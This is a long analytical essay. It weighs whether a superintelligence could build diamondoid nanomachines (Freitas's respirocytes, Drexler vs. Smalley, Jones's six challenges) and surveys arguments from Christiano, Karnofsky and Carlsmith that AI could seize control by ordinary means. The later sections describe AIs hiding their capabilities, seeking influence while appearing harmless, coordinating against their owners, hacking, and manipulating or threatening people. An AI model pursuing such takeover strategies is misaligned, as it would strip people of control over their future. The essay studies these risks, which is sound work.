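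titotal disputed the chemistry in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Covalent bonds, the strong kind found in diamond, run the whole length of every protein chain. In a typical folded sheet, by titotal's rough count, they make up about 90 percent of the bonds, and hydrogen bonds make up the rest. Some proteins also have strong sulfur bridges that pin one fold to another. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams held together with sticky tape are about as strong as the tape.

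I think of this exchange as a draw on the chemistry.

 titotal's count is correct, but it doesn't answer the point about weakest joints. On the other hand, the rule about weakest joints is too simple. An organic chemist whom titotal quotes explained that weak bonds add up. If someone tries to pull a single strand out of a Kevlar or collagen fibre, a long enough strand will snap before it slides out, because the many weak bonds along its length are together stronger than the one covalent chain. bhauth made the same point about the cellulose fibres in wood.

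"Strength" also covers resistance to pulling, squeezing and sudden blows, and a material can be good at one and bad at another. Bone withstands less pulling than many woods but more squeezing. In large objects, cracks usually affect strength more than bond energies do. bhauth cites diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick that broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, which is worse than carbon fibre. Large diamonds also shatter easily. One commenter found fracture toughness values, which measure resistance to cracking, of about 2 for ordinary diamond and 2 to 4 for bone. But specially structured diamond reached 26.6, so diamond's brittleness depends on its structure.

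Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't expected that a diamond rod might break before a bone under a sharp blow, and said that if so, it would change his sense of which metaphors were valid. He also accepted that each bond in bone mineral is as strong as a bond in diamond, and that bone is weaker mostly because of its irregular structure and fault lines. The argument from weak forces therefore applies much better to soft flesh than to bone.

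The comparison of bond energies also exaggerates how much a designer could gain. It suggests a factor of 30 to 800. A physicist who broadly sided with Yudkowsky guessed that the toughest material they could imagine, an interlocking composite of diamond and graphene, would be less than ten times as tough as bone, tooth and spider silk, though that would still be remarkable.

Weak bonds are also useful. An enzyme grips a molecule, changes shape around it, helps it react and lets go, which would be much harder if it held the molecule with covalent bonds. Much of the dispute about positioning single atoms concerns this problem. A cell can also break a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, while broken diamond is very hard to recycle. But the chemist titotal quotes noted that some small, entirely covalent catalysts do the same job as enzymes, though they are generally less active. Stiffness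 can even help if the stiff parts don't get in the way.

Some readers wondered why strength mattered so much. Yudkowsky said he leads with it because people tend to assume that anything able to grow and heal must be soft. His larger argument requires a superintelligence to have its own manufacturing, which he thinks repurposed algae might provide. That version doesn't require diamond, but it works only if someone could get algae to make things very unlike algae.

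### Freitas's artificial red blood cell

Freitas published the design of an artificial red blood cell in 1998, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to estimate how far biology is from the limit. *Respirocytes* (2002) describes a hollow diamond-like sphere one thousandth of a millimetre across, made of 18 billion atoms, with separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. Tiny rotors pick molecules out of the blood and push them into the tanks, or release them. Glucose from the blood supplies the power, and an onboard computer controls the pumping.

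The advantage comes from storing oxygen at higher pressure. Natural red cells store it at the equivalent of about half an atmosphere. Freitas assumed that flawless diamond or sapphire could safely take 100,000 atmospheres, then set the working pressure at 1,000 to leave a hundredfold margin. By his calculation, the artificial cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as natural ones. A person who had about a litre of fluid added to their blood, half of it these devices, could hold their breath for nearly four hours.

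Real diamond is weaker than perfect diamond, but Freitas's design would still have a margin, though an uncomfortably small one, if its tank walls were only as strong as the films bhauth cites. Those films broke at the equivalent of roughly 2,300 to 4,000 atmospheres, which would reduce the margin from a hundred to somewhere between two and four. Very small crystals can also be stronger than large ones because they have less room for flaws. Drexler made a related point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), where he said that flaws weaken covalent solids, so these materials would benefit especially from atomic precision.

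The pressure tank is the easy part, however. The oxygen advantage also depends on the rotors, power plants, sensors and computer, and nobody has built any of them to Freitas's specifications. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the exact design might not work, but they reply that doubting one design is different from believing that no artificial cell could ever carry hundreds of times more oxygen. That's fair, but it weakens the lower bound, because a design that might fail hasn't been shown to be possible. The claim becomes that some other, unspecified design would probably work.

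### What a calculation can show

Drexler calls this kind of work "exploratory engineering", or "theoretical applied science" in an appendix to *Nanosystems*. It applies reliable theories to things that nobody can make yet. Nanotechnology Now describes it as a bridge between science, which tests theories, and engineering, which uses the ones that have proved reliable. Drexler leaves out poorly understood physics, picks designs because they are easy to analyse, and allows generous margins. The results are supposed to be "conservative lower bounds" on performance.

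Drexler, for example, calculates how often heat would make a molecular arm miss its target. He treats the arm as a spring of stiffness *s*. At temperature *T*, random thermal motion shifts the tip by a typical distance of √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*s*), where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre at room temperature, that is about 0.014 nanometres. The arm can typically be off by about 0.15 nanometres, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, without missing its target. Bending it that far takes more than 50 times the typical thermal energy *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, which random motion almost never supplies at once. Drexler concludes that a suitable design could keep errors from heat down to about one in 10<sup>15</sup> operations.

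Anyone with a physics textbook can check this calculation, and it is good evidence against the claim that heat must ruin any molecular machine. But it assumes that an arm this stiff exists and that its tip performs the right reaction when it arrives.

Later work suggests that some of the estimates in *Nanosystems* were cautious. In 1992, Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic computers. Four years later, he and Merkle analysed a different kind of computer and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though this analysis was less conservative. Drexler's sketch of a positioning arm needed millions of atoms, and someone later drew one with 2,596. The supplement also shows a planetary gear, in which small gears circle a central one, with only about 3,500 atoms, compared with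 about 10,000 in haemoglobin. But the smaller arm and the gear are also drawings, so they are evidence about what designers can specify rather than what anyone can make.

Drexler acknowledges that the stiff covalent structures his method relies on are easy to model but among the hardest to make. They are easy to model because small errors in the calculated forces hardly change their shape, whereas a protein's shape depends on a delicate balance of weak forces. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, he described a range of technologies, from soft ones that are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, to hard ones that are simple to design but that nobody can make yet. The designs that support the lower bound come from the hard end, where calculations are most trustworthy but people have the least practical experience.

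Readers who have studied the calculations tend to find them respectable but incomplete. Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and nothing that clearly broke a physical law, but said that many vital parts remained "black boxes". Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thought the maths worked well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would not be as fast or strong as the book suggests, and found only a handful of relevant experiments. Even Freitas and Merkle, who want to build assemblers, wrote that the book made a persuasive case for feasibility but did not supply a design. They defend such work by arguing that people who can't think systematically about what they can't yet build will take longer to build it. The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* goes further and calls long-range forecasts that ignore such work complete nonsense at best, though it admits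 that many people hold the field in low repute.

Feynman's estimate that all the world's books would fit in a speck of dust shows that such calculations can be right about what physics allows but nearly useless for predicting when anyone will achieve it. He was right that enormous miniaturisation was possible, at a time when few people expected it. But according to the supplement, a modern two-terabyte memory card holds about one fifty-seventh as many bits as he calculated, in a storage element nearly five times as wide as his speck. After more than sixty years of work by one of the richest industries in the world, the card is still about 6,000 times less dense than the speck.

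### Why one success might be enough

The supplement answers most objections to particular designs by pointing out that engineers need only one design that works. Every flying machine of the seventeenth century failed, but people later built one that flew. Yudkowsky and Soares think, based on history, that success is likely when the task is concrete, physics permits it and any method will do.

If a hundred approaches each have a 2 percent chance of working, and their chances are independent, at least one will work about 87 percent of the time. But approaches to the same goal often share an obstacle. If every route to a diamond machine needs a reliable way to add carbon atoms in exact places, and no such way is practical, then all of them will fail, however many there are.

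Defenders can avoid a shared obstacle by considering a wider range of materials. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told Jones that molecular manufacturing was never limited to diamond and that other covalent solids would work for many purposes. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works on moving single atoms, answered that each material would have its own chemical problems, which someone would have to solve in detail. Both can be right, since considering more materials gives more chances of success, but Drexler's calculations for diamond don't support the alternatives.

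titotal accepts that evolution has probably not produced the best possible molecular machines, but thinks that anyone in a hurry should build on what it has produced. DNA and proteins have had more than three billion years of testing across a whole planet, and a new system would have to start from nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that physical possibility doesn't guarantee that early superhuman AIs could build machines near the physical limits. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they see the problem as mostly one of thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long.

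## The case that the proposed nanomachines would not work

A superintelligence should be good at building molecular machines if the task is mostly a problem of thinking, but some scientists reject that premise. A few have argued that the machines are chemically impossible, so no amount of thinking would help. Others grant that nobody has proved the machines impossible, but think the unsolved problems are much harder than supporters admit.

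Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow cages of carbon atoms, was the best-known person to call the machines impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never". According to Rintamaki, public fear of grey goo prompted the article. Smalley worried that nanotechnology would lose public support because of such fears. He also said that reading *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field.

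### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley based his objection on how chemical bonds work. The electrons that hold two atoms together also respond to the position and type of every other atom nearby. He argued that a robot arm inserting one atom into a structure would therefore have to control the surrounding atoms too, or they would move to wherever their energy is lowest. He estimated that an ordinary reaction involves five to fifteen atoms, and thought each would need its own arm.

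All this has to happen in a space about one nanometre across. The arms are made of atoms too, so they can't be much thinner than the atoms they handle, and there isn't room for them all. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the tip of an arm would bond to the atom it was carrying and often couldn't release it in the right place. In the article, he called both problems "fundamental" and unavoidable.

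Freitas and Merkle replied that many reactions need far fewer manipulators, because often only two molecules take part. One molecule can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, as experimenters had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If a site is too cramped, ordinary chemistry could first make parts of 10 to 100 atoms, which a machine would then join. The ribosome similarly joins amino acids that are already made.

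In response to the objection that nanomachines would stick to the parts they were placing, Freitas and Merkle argued that some unworkable reactions don't rule out workable ones. The ribosome avoids this problem because the reaction that extends the protein chain also frees one of the molecules that carried the parts.

These replies show that the two problems aren't fundamental, since the ribosome has neither. But they don't establish how many useful reactions exist outside biology, or whether there are enough to build stiff materials such as diamond.

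### The letters between Drexler and Smalley

Drexler answered Smalley in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letter to readers of *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, along with Smalley's reply and one more letter from each man.

Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a straw man. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, in which bonds alone hold the atoms together. He wrote that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers".

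Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would contain enzymes. He asked where they would come from, how the machine would select the right one and how it would detect damaged ones. He also objected that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make many materials, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He argued that an assembler that depended on water would be a form of life, with life's limits, while one that didn't would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

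Drexler had mentioned enzymes only to show that precise chemistry is possible without fingers. He now explained that his nanofactories would have computers, conveyors and positioning devices, like an ordinary factory, and no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do the job of a solvent or catalyst.

Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. Drexler thought that, with well-chosen ingredients, each device could perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and he expected that nanofactories could use similar chemistry. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to choose different conditions or a different product.

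Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions, and that an arm that moves in only a few directions can't guide them along it. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler implicitly agreed with him. That confuses whether a machine is possible with whether anyone knows how to build it.

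Some later accounts, such as *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, credit Smalley with showing why the mechanical picture fails at this scale. Richard Jones, also a sceptic, disagreed. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT is molecular nanotechnology), he argued that Smalley's point about many dimensions would also rule out ordinary chemistry.

Chemists usually get a respectable amount of the product they want without guiding the molecules in a flask. Jones explained this with a landscape in which height stands for energy. The starting molecules sit in one deep valley and the products in another, with a mountain pass between them. Nearly all the molecules that get across use the pass, because every other route is much higher. Fixing one of the molecules to a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong, so it should make the problem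 easier. Jones also cited an experiment in which a microscope tip joined two molecules, though only at 20 degrees above absolute zero and with electrical help from the tip.

Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, although those that work without it still can't make steel. Chris Phoenix replied under Jones's post that researchers had studied how enzymes work without water for two decades, and that some work better that way.

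The remaining part of Smalley's case is the possibility that very few reactions would work. That may well be true, and neither man settled it in his letters. But it is a much weaker claim than "never", and chemists can investigate it one reaction at a time.

### Jones's six challenges

According to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, many scientists dismissed Drexler's robots as science fiction too absurd to consider. Jones took the proposals seriously. In late 2005 he posted *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, in which he listed what would have to go right and tried to phrase each objection as a question that researchers could start working on.

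The gears and bearings in the published designs are small, oddly shaped clusters of atoms, and Jones doubted that they would keep their shapes. Designers had checked them with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has its usual number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. But atoms at real surfaces often shift into a new pattern, and some tiny diamond crystals are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon. The machine parts are mostly surface, and many of their bonds are strained. They might still keep their shapes if rearranging their atoms took enough energy, which is why ordinary diamond doesn't turn into graphite at room temperature. Jones wanted quantum-mechanical calculations for the actual parts.

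Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, a rebuttal to another of Jones's articles, points out that most nanodiamond crystals don't turn to graphite if other atoms cap the loose bonds at the surface. This is a good answer for compact crystals, but Jones expected trouble mainly with other shapes, such as gears. When a supporter cited new simulations of placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, Jones welcomed the work but replied that it tested one building step and didn't show that a finished or half-finished gear would hold together.

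Heat keeps all these parts flexing. Jones thought Drexler had calculated correctly that the tip of a positioning arm could stay within an atom's width of its target, but he wasn't sure this was enough. A machine has many parts that must fit one another, and their supports shake too. The simulations he had seen left out this motion by holding the supports still. The Foresight rebuttal says that diamond-like motors, unlike biological ones, don't need thermal noise to work, but Jones was asking whether they could work despite it.

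Friction and sticking get worse as machines shrink, because small things have more surface relative to their volume. Many microscopic machines already fail when parts touch and stay stuck. Supporters expect perfectly clean diamond surfaces to avoid this, and Jones agreed that such surfaces should slide easily if their atoms don't line up. Experiments have demonstrated this kind of sliding, according to the Foresight rebuttal. But the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low in the cases where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. Even a little friction could be serious in a machine with so much internal surface running at such high power, because the heat it produces makes the parts more likely to rearrange.

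One supporter suggested running the machines slower and cooler. That would help, but it would also reduce their output, which is part of their appeal. Drexler had told Smalley that parts a million times smaller could move a million times as often, and so produce a million times as much for their weight.

The machines also need a source of power. The motor in *Nanosystems* works like a Van de Graaff generator (which builds up static electricity) run backwards. Jones thought it ingenious, but noted that Drexler had given only an outline and hadn't specified the materials. Its metal contacts would stick if they touched, so electrons would have to jump a tiny gap between them. The current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, which heat would constantly change. A supporter proposed powering early machines with lasers instead. That might work, but supporters base their expectation of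 very high power on Drexler's motor.

Jones's fifth challenge was keeping the inside of the machinery clean. Stray molecules would react with the exposed surfaces and damage them, so the machinery needs an extremely good vacuum. The Foresight rebuttal relies on sealed housings to protect the gears. But a factory has to let raw materials in and products out, and Jones wrote that anyone who has used a laboratory vacuum system knows the openings cause all the problems. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but the pumps are flexible and sometimes make mistakes, which a cell can tolerate.

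Jones asked for a rigid valve that would keep out all oxygen and water. This standard was too strict, and he later said that thermodynamics rules out perfect separation by osmosis. One supporter proposed allowing a few failures per million. Whether that is good enough depends on how much contamination a nanofactory could tolerate.

Jones's final challenge concerned how to develop the proposed nanomachines. Freitas wanted to work directly on diamond with microscope tips, which Jones considered formidably difficult. Drexler's route went from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones, and Jones thought this required a jump between incompatible environments and design approaches. "I simply don't see how it could happen," he wrote, and asked for a concrete proposal.

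All six are claims that the work would be difficult. Jones said in the comments that there was no proof the programme wouldn't work. If he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop it, he would reject the proposal but suggest $2 million for preliminary studies. He was becoming more doubtful mainly because so little was happening. He had just looked through more than 500 papers on DNA nanotechnology, which was also a small field with little funding and no quick profits, but molecular manufacturing had only a handful. A supporter blamed the shortage on a lack of money and the risk to scientists' careers, but Jones thought most scientists had looked at the idea and not found it promising.

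Freitas and Merkle argue that anyone who calls assemblers impossible has to rule out every possible design, because a single workable one would disprove the claim. An undecided reader of Jones's post replied that people who promise human immortality should have to show that their technology works. Freitas and Merkle are right about what a proof of impossibility requires, but the lack of one doesn't make assemblers likely.

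Their own forecast was wrong, which is a reason for caution. They noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated self-copying toy and the first automatic one. Applying the same interval to microscopic replicators, they tentatively suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They had said that the schedule depended more on funding than on technical difficulty, so they could attribute the delay to a lack of money, but Jones's challenges suggest that technical difficulty mattered at least as much.

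### What the official reviews concluded

Drexler had twice urged Smalley to support an independent scientific review. A US law dated 3 December 2003, two days after their exchange appeared, led to a similar review. The law called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could make materials and devices. The National Research Council committee that wrote *A Matter of Size* (2006) could easily answer yes, because manufacturers already used self-assembly for both. It then chose to consider the harder question of whether people could build complex systems with molecular precision.

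The committee left this possibility open, writing that many scientists foresee that people will eventually be able to build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. But making large objects this way would require very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. It called scaling up from experiments with microscope tips "still a daunting task".

The committee had trouble judging the proposals because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to try to predict them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

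Supporters welcomed that recommendation, and Foresight Institute put it in the title of *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The review doesn't support Smalley's "never", but it also counts against the lower-bound argument. If nobody can reliably predict how fast or efficient these systems could be, the figures in *Nanosystems* aren't a safe minimum for what a superintelligence could achieve.

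In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in their joint 2004 report on nanotechnologies. They found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing concerns. They were judging how such machines might be developed and how soon, and left open whether physics allows them.

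### Whether the machine would have to be an enzyme

Smalley's last letter also contained an argument that has held up better than his argument about fingers. He wrote that a machine would need a fairly large group of other atoms to hold two molecules, activate them and bring them together so that they react in just the right way. It would need "something very much like an enzyme". In a 2023 post about microscopic self-replicating machines, bhauth extended this argument.

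In bhauth's version of the argument, a machine that lives off its surroundings has to pick particular molecules out of a mixture. To do that, it needs a surface whose chemical groups match the molecule. The surface has to change shape to grip the molecule and to use the energy from one reaction to drive another. Anything that can change shape like this at ordinary temperatures is held together partly by weak bonds, so heat makes it flex, and a rigid arm holding it can't place atoms accurately.

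The machine would also need a liquid inside, because dry parts would clump together, and water is the best liquid for this. The design would then have enzymes and water, and it would need ribosomes to make the enzymes, so the mechanical arms would be useful only for making more arms.

One answer, suggested by Drexler's 2003 letter, is that a tool that handles only one kind of molecule doesn't have to recognise it. A factory with purified ingredients could therefore do much of what an enzyme does by positioning molecules, instead of relying on their fit with the tool. When a reader asked bhauth about simulated tools that place carbon on diamond and look nothing like enzymes, bhauth replied that the tools need a high vacuum and ingredients too reactive for any enzyme-like system to make.

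Another reader objected that bhauth tends to change one feature of biology at a time and find that it causes a problem somewhere else. Several changes together might avoid the problems each causes alone. For example, a machine that ran on electricity wouldn't need to carry fuel molecules into a vacuum. A third reader accepted that the physical challenges were real but suspected that a hybrid, with rigid parts where they help and biological ones elsewhere, could avoid them. Nobody in the discussion showed that such a hybrid would work, but bhauth's argument would have to rule it out.

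The argument is stronger against some machines than others. A desktop nanofactory could have electricity and pure chemicals delivered, and larger equipment could maintain its vacuum. A replicator that spreads through the open air would have to find, sort and purify everything itself, in a body smaller than a grain of dust. When Smalley pressed him, Drexler defended the factory and said it involved "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The "diamondoid bacteria" in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" are such a swarm. Even if a nanofactory made the first of them, they would still have to copy themselves outdoors, so Drexler's best replies to the chemists don't apply to that part of the scenario.

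### What both sides accept

According to Freitas and Merkle, only ill-informed critics still claimed by the time of these exchanges that heat or quantum effects rule out all molecular machines. Smalley and Jones did not make that claim. Drexler accepted that some reactions would give the wrong product and that a nanofactory would take a large engineering effort in several stages. The Foresight rebuttal says that supporters had known for years about the genuine challenges on Jones's list and many others he hadn't mentioned.

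They also agree about some of the next steps. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* suggested that they might agree more than it seems, because Drexler often wrote approvingly about DNA nanotechnology. Jones wanted more experiments and fewer debates. He joined the working group for the Foresight Institute's roadmap to molecular manufacturing because he thought it was a step in the right direction.

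## The case that AI could take control by ordinary means

Many of the people who worry most about AI would hardly change their minds if the sceptics were right that nobody, however intelligent, will ever build a nanofactory. They think AI systems could take control using things that already exist or that companies are already trying to build, such as computers, money, hacking tools, robots, and people they could hire.

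### Why something duller would probably happen first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shares many of Yudkowsky's fears but doesn't believe the story about nanomachines. In June 2022 he answered "AGI Ruin" with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He accepted that if people were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, it could easily build nanotechnology and overpower everyone. But he thought this was very unlikely to happen. He wrote that by the time any AI can do this, other AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

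Christiano argued that beating humanity with molecular machines takes a very high level of ability, and that AIs will probably pass through many lower levels first. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides what it can do while it waits for its chance. Christiano replied that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out the ones that hold back. So before any AI can develop nanotechnology, people should already have seen one do something slightly less impressive. A commenter on the post added that a takeover story should be about the first AI strong enough to try. The commenter argued that either this AI is much weaker than the one in "AGI Ruin", or people already have well-behaved AIs of about the same strength to help them.

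Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AIs will permanently disempower humanity, quite possibly in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity to resist. He guessed that letting AIs control killer robots might bring the coup forward, but by less than a year compared with a world where AIs only do research.

Christiano also doubts that anyone needs a pivotal act, which was Yudkowsky's other proposed use for nanotechnology. He thinks well-behaved AIs could lower the risk gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the easy opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow. A company that performed a pivotal act would usually need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to control the world against all opposition. Christiano expects that existing governments would correctly see this as a threat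 to their existence. If he is right, preventing catastrophe doesn't require nanotechnology either.

He says he states most of these disagreements without arguing for them. The one about nanotechnology depends on AI progress being fairly gradual. If an AI went from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within a few weeks inside one company, neither the boring disasters nor the better research would have time to come first.

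### Losing control a little at a time

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described how a less dramatic disaster might unfold, without nanomachines or any other new weapon. Its first half is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it works best when success can be measured. For example, it's easy to check whether Bob voted for Alice, but much harder to check whether Alice will help create the kind of society Bob wants. An AI that police use to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, but it could also score well by suppressing complaints.

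For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to do this, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. Meanwhile, many people really would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, even as people gradually lose any real ability to influence where their society is going.

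In the second half, some AIs want influence for their own purposes. Training could easily produce and keep such AIs, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Eventually people might depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once, and the AIs would then have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It might involve no violence, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that nothing happened.

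Christiano didn't claim to know the details and wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. This lack of detail makes his account hard to refute, much as it does Yudkowsky's. But researchers can already study parts of it, such as whether training produces AIs that seek influence, whereas nobody can test a superintelligence's design for a nanofactory.

The scenario in *What failure looks like* may also involve armed force. In the comments, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, complained that readers would think it involved no robot armies. The news site Vox had just described the first half as a future in which people become irrelevant. Shulman argued that the AIs end up controlling the means of force, however they get there. Christiano agreed that robot armies matter in the second half. But he thought "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war",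 so he still expected people to lose control earlier.

He also said the gradual stage might be short, with robots taking over perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. Shulman doubted it would last at all. He thought people who still had fairly well-behaved AIs would use them to fix the problems, and people who could no longer fix them would soon lose nearly everything. Both men therefore expected machines to hold physical power in the end, but neither thought the machines had to be microscopic.

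### Whether human-level AIs would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the AIs needn't be superintelligent either. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), "defeat" means to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He first summarises Bostrom's case, in which a vastly superior mind invents overpowering technology. He then supposes that an AI can do only what a person working remotely at a computer can do.

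The argument depends on AI taking far more computing to train than to run. If training takes an amount of computing *C* and running one copy for a year takes *c*, then after training, the same amount of computing can run *C*/*c* copies for a year. Karnofsky took estimates of both amounts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumed that the first such AI would arrive around 2036, and got several hundred million copies.

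That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If the copies could earn as much as well-paid scientists, programmers and traders, they could buy more computers. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. Karnofsky thought their numbers could quickly reach billions.

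The figure depends on two estimates. If running a copy takes ten times as much computing power as estimated, there will be a tenth as many copies, and Karnofsky's method also gives a smaller number if the AI arrives before 2036. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise number. Even a tenth of the figure would be tens of millions of skilled workers who could share what they learned and wouldn't need sleep.

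The bigger assumption is that the AIs would work together against people. Karnofsky stipulates this at the start, when he asks readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. He argues here that such AIs could win, and leaves the question of why they might coordinate for later essays.

Karnofsky answers the question of how AIs could be dangerous without bodies by imagining a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would surely worry about them. AIs could also recruit human allies, earn money and operate robots from a distance. Karnofsky expects people to give AIs much of this power themselves, because companies will profit from putting AIs throughout the economy, and perhaps in charge of robots and weapons.

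Other people expect a balance of power, in which many companies and governments have AIs that keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs on every side cooperate with each other instead of with their owners. That is a big assumption, since having many AIs doesn't mean they will act together. Christiano argued in 2022 that developers could train some AIs to find persuasive objections to what others propose, and keep the ones that do it well, without relying on the AIs wanting to oppose one another. It is an open question whether this would still work on AIs much more capable than their developers.

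### What the AIs would have to do

Large numbers alone would not give AIs control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined what else it would take. He divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The fifth is that some of the AIs' efforts to gain power will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity. It assumes the first four are true, which means that people have already deployed AIs that plan and understand how power works, and that these AIs have sought power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage.

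These AIs have to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They may be worse than people at others, so they don't have to be superintelligent. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or a single AI that rules the world. He compares us to chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the planet even though no one human controls it. Many competing AIs could likewise leave people without a say, even if none of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

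He then goes through the means that AIs might use, giving their limits about as much attention as their power. Money can buy computers and labour, but how much an AI can get depends on where it starts and who is competing with it. More computers would let an AI run more copies of itself, but chip factories cost billions of dollars. Developing new technology may require laboratories and workers, which other people are likely to notice. An AI could pay, persuade or threaten people into helping, and it could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons much more easily than ones that need human crews. An AI that outperforms any individual might not outperform a large organisation with good tools and AIs of its own.

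Hacking would help with several of these, and AIs have recently become much better at it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. No defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Carlsmith wrote that what matters is how an AI would fare against the defences of its own time, and a test without defenders can't fully measure that.

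An AI could use any of these means without replacing people immediately. If it governs through people it pays or manipulates, they can keep running the power stations while it builds robots. How long it would have to rely on them depends partly on how fast a robot industry could grow. Killing everyone is much harder, and researchers at the think tank RAND have examined it separately. The case for ordinary means therefore gives more support to Carlsmith's conclusion that people could permanently lose control than to the sudden extinction described in "AGI Ruin".

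In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology let it win immediately, though they expect that one would. Their claim is narrower than Karnofsky's, because it concerns a mind far better than ours, while he thinks that enough minds of ordinary ability would be sufficient.

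### Whether people would have time to respond

Ordinary means are slower and easier to detect than replicating nanomachines, and they depend on many people. Banks notice missing money, and workers can refuse to cooperate. Much of the best case against a successful takeover comes from Carlsmith's own report. If an AI tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, its developer may notice and shut it down. Early AIs will also be worse at judging what they can get away with, so people should see some failed attempts while AIs are still weak enough to control.

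Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way". Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. Carlsmith thinks people have held back from dangerous or objectionable technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to build less nuclear power, and people have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would react to an attempted takeover.

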